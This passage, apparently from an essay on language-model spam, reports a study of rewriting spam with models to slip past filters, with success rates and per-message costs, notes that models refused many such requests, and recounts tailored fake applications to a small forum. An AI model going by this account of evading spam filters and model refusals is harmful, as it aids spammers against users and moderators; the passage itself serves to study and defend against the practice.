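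| Headers | Original spam missed | Caught spam that passed after rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 38.3% | 9.4% |
| A few basic ones | 91% | 73.7% |

The 73.7% figure that drew attention covers only 137 messages, because the filter missed nearly all the original spam once its headers were removed. The emails were also almost 20 years old, and Josten and Weis used the filter's default settings. With the original headers in place, the filter still caught more than nine in ten rewritten messages, which supports the view that a filter should look beyond the text. Replacing suspicious words one at a time, the spammers' traditional method, worked at most 0.4% of the time.

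Rewriting an email with a model cost 0.17 cents. A new version for each of a million recipients would have cost a spammer $1,700, over 200 times what the Storm botnet's pharmacy campaign could have earned from that many messages. Sending each version to 1,000 people would have cut the cost to $1.70 per million messages, but a provider could then have recognized the copies by their similarity again. Cheaper models weaken that protection because spammers can afford more versions and send fewer copies of each.

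GPT-3.5 Turbo refused about a fifth of the rewriting requests, and the newer GPT-4o refused nearly 95%. Email users had never before had a defence built into the spammer's writing tool. It works only against spammers who use a guarded model and make their purpose obvious, as these requests did.

By 2025, moderators of small forums were seeing spam tailored to their communities. Kingsbury's *The Future of Forums is Lies, I Guess* describes a social media server for about 600 queer people interested in leather and kink. Applicants write a sentence or two about their connection to the community, and in almost six years this had kept out all but a handful of spammers. Then a user named "mrfr" sent a plausible application that mentioned consent and particular interests. Kingsbury approved it, and within hours the account was advertising a market research report on batteries.

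Other servers had received applications from accounts with the same name, each tailored to the server's community. One claimed an interest in experimental art and another in existential reflection. Kingsbury suspects an automated campaign but can't prove that a machine wrote the applications. A person could have written them, but would hardly have made a profit from such small audiences. In the essay on blog comments, Kingsbury estimates that before 2023 a spammer would have paid someone a few cents for each tailored comment.

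The administrators recognized the campaign by comparing notes. The accounts shared a name and linked to the same website, mistakes that would be easy to avoid next time. Kingsbury sees no reliable way to reject such applications based on their text without also rejecting real people. A better classifier would not help much if the two kinds of application read alike.

Defenders can also use language models to sort a huge number of suspicious passages so that people need to read only a few, as Google did in its web scan. This works when the harmful text looks out of place. A well-tailored application looks ordinary, so moderators need evidence from outside the text, such as what else the applicant has posted or whether anyone knows them.

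They can also make joining harder. In a comment on Kingsbury's essay, Tim Bray reports that another server, CoSocial, charges $50 a year, and he doubts that any spammer's business could survive the fee. Kingsbury considered admitting only people who had met a moderator in person, but this would exclude those who are isolated or can't safely be open about their sexuality, who may need the forum most.
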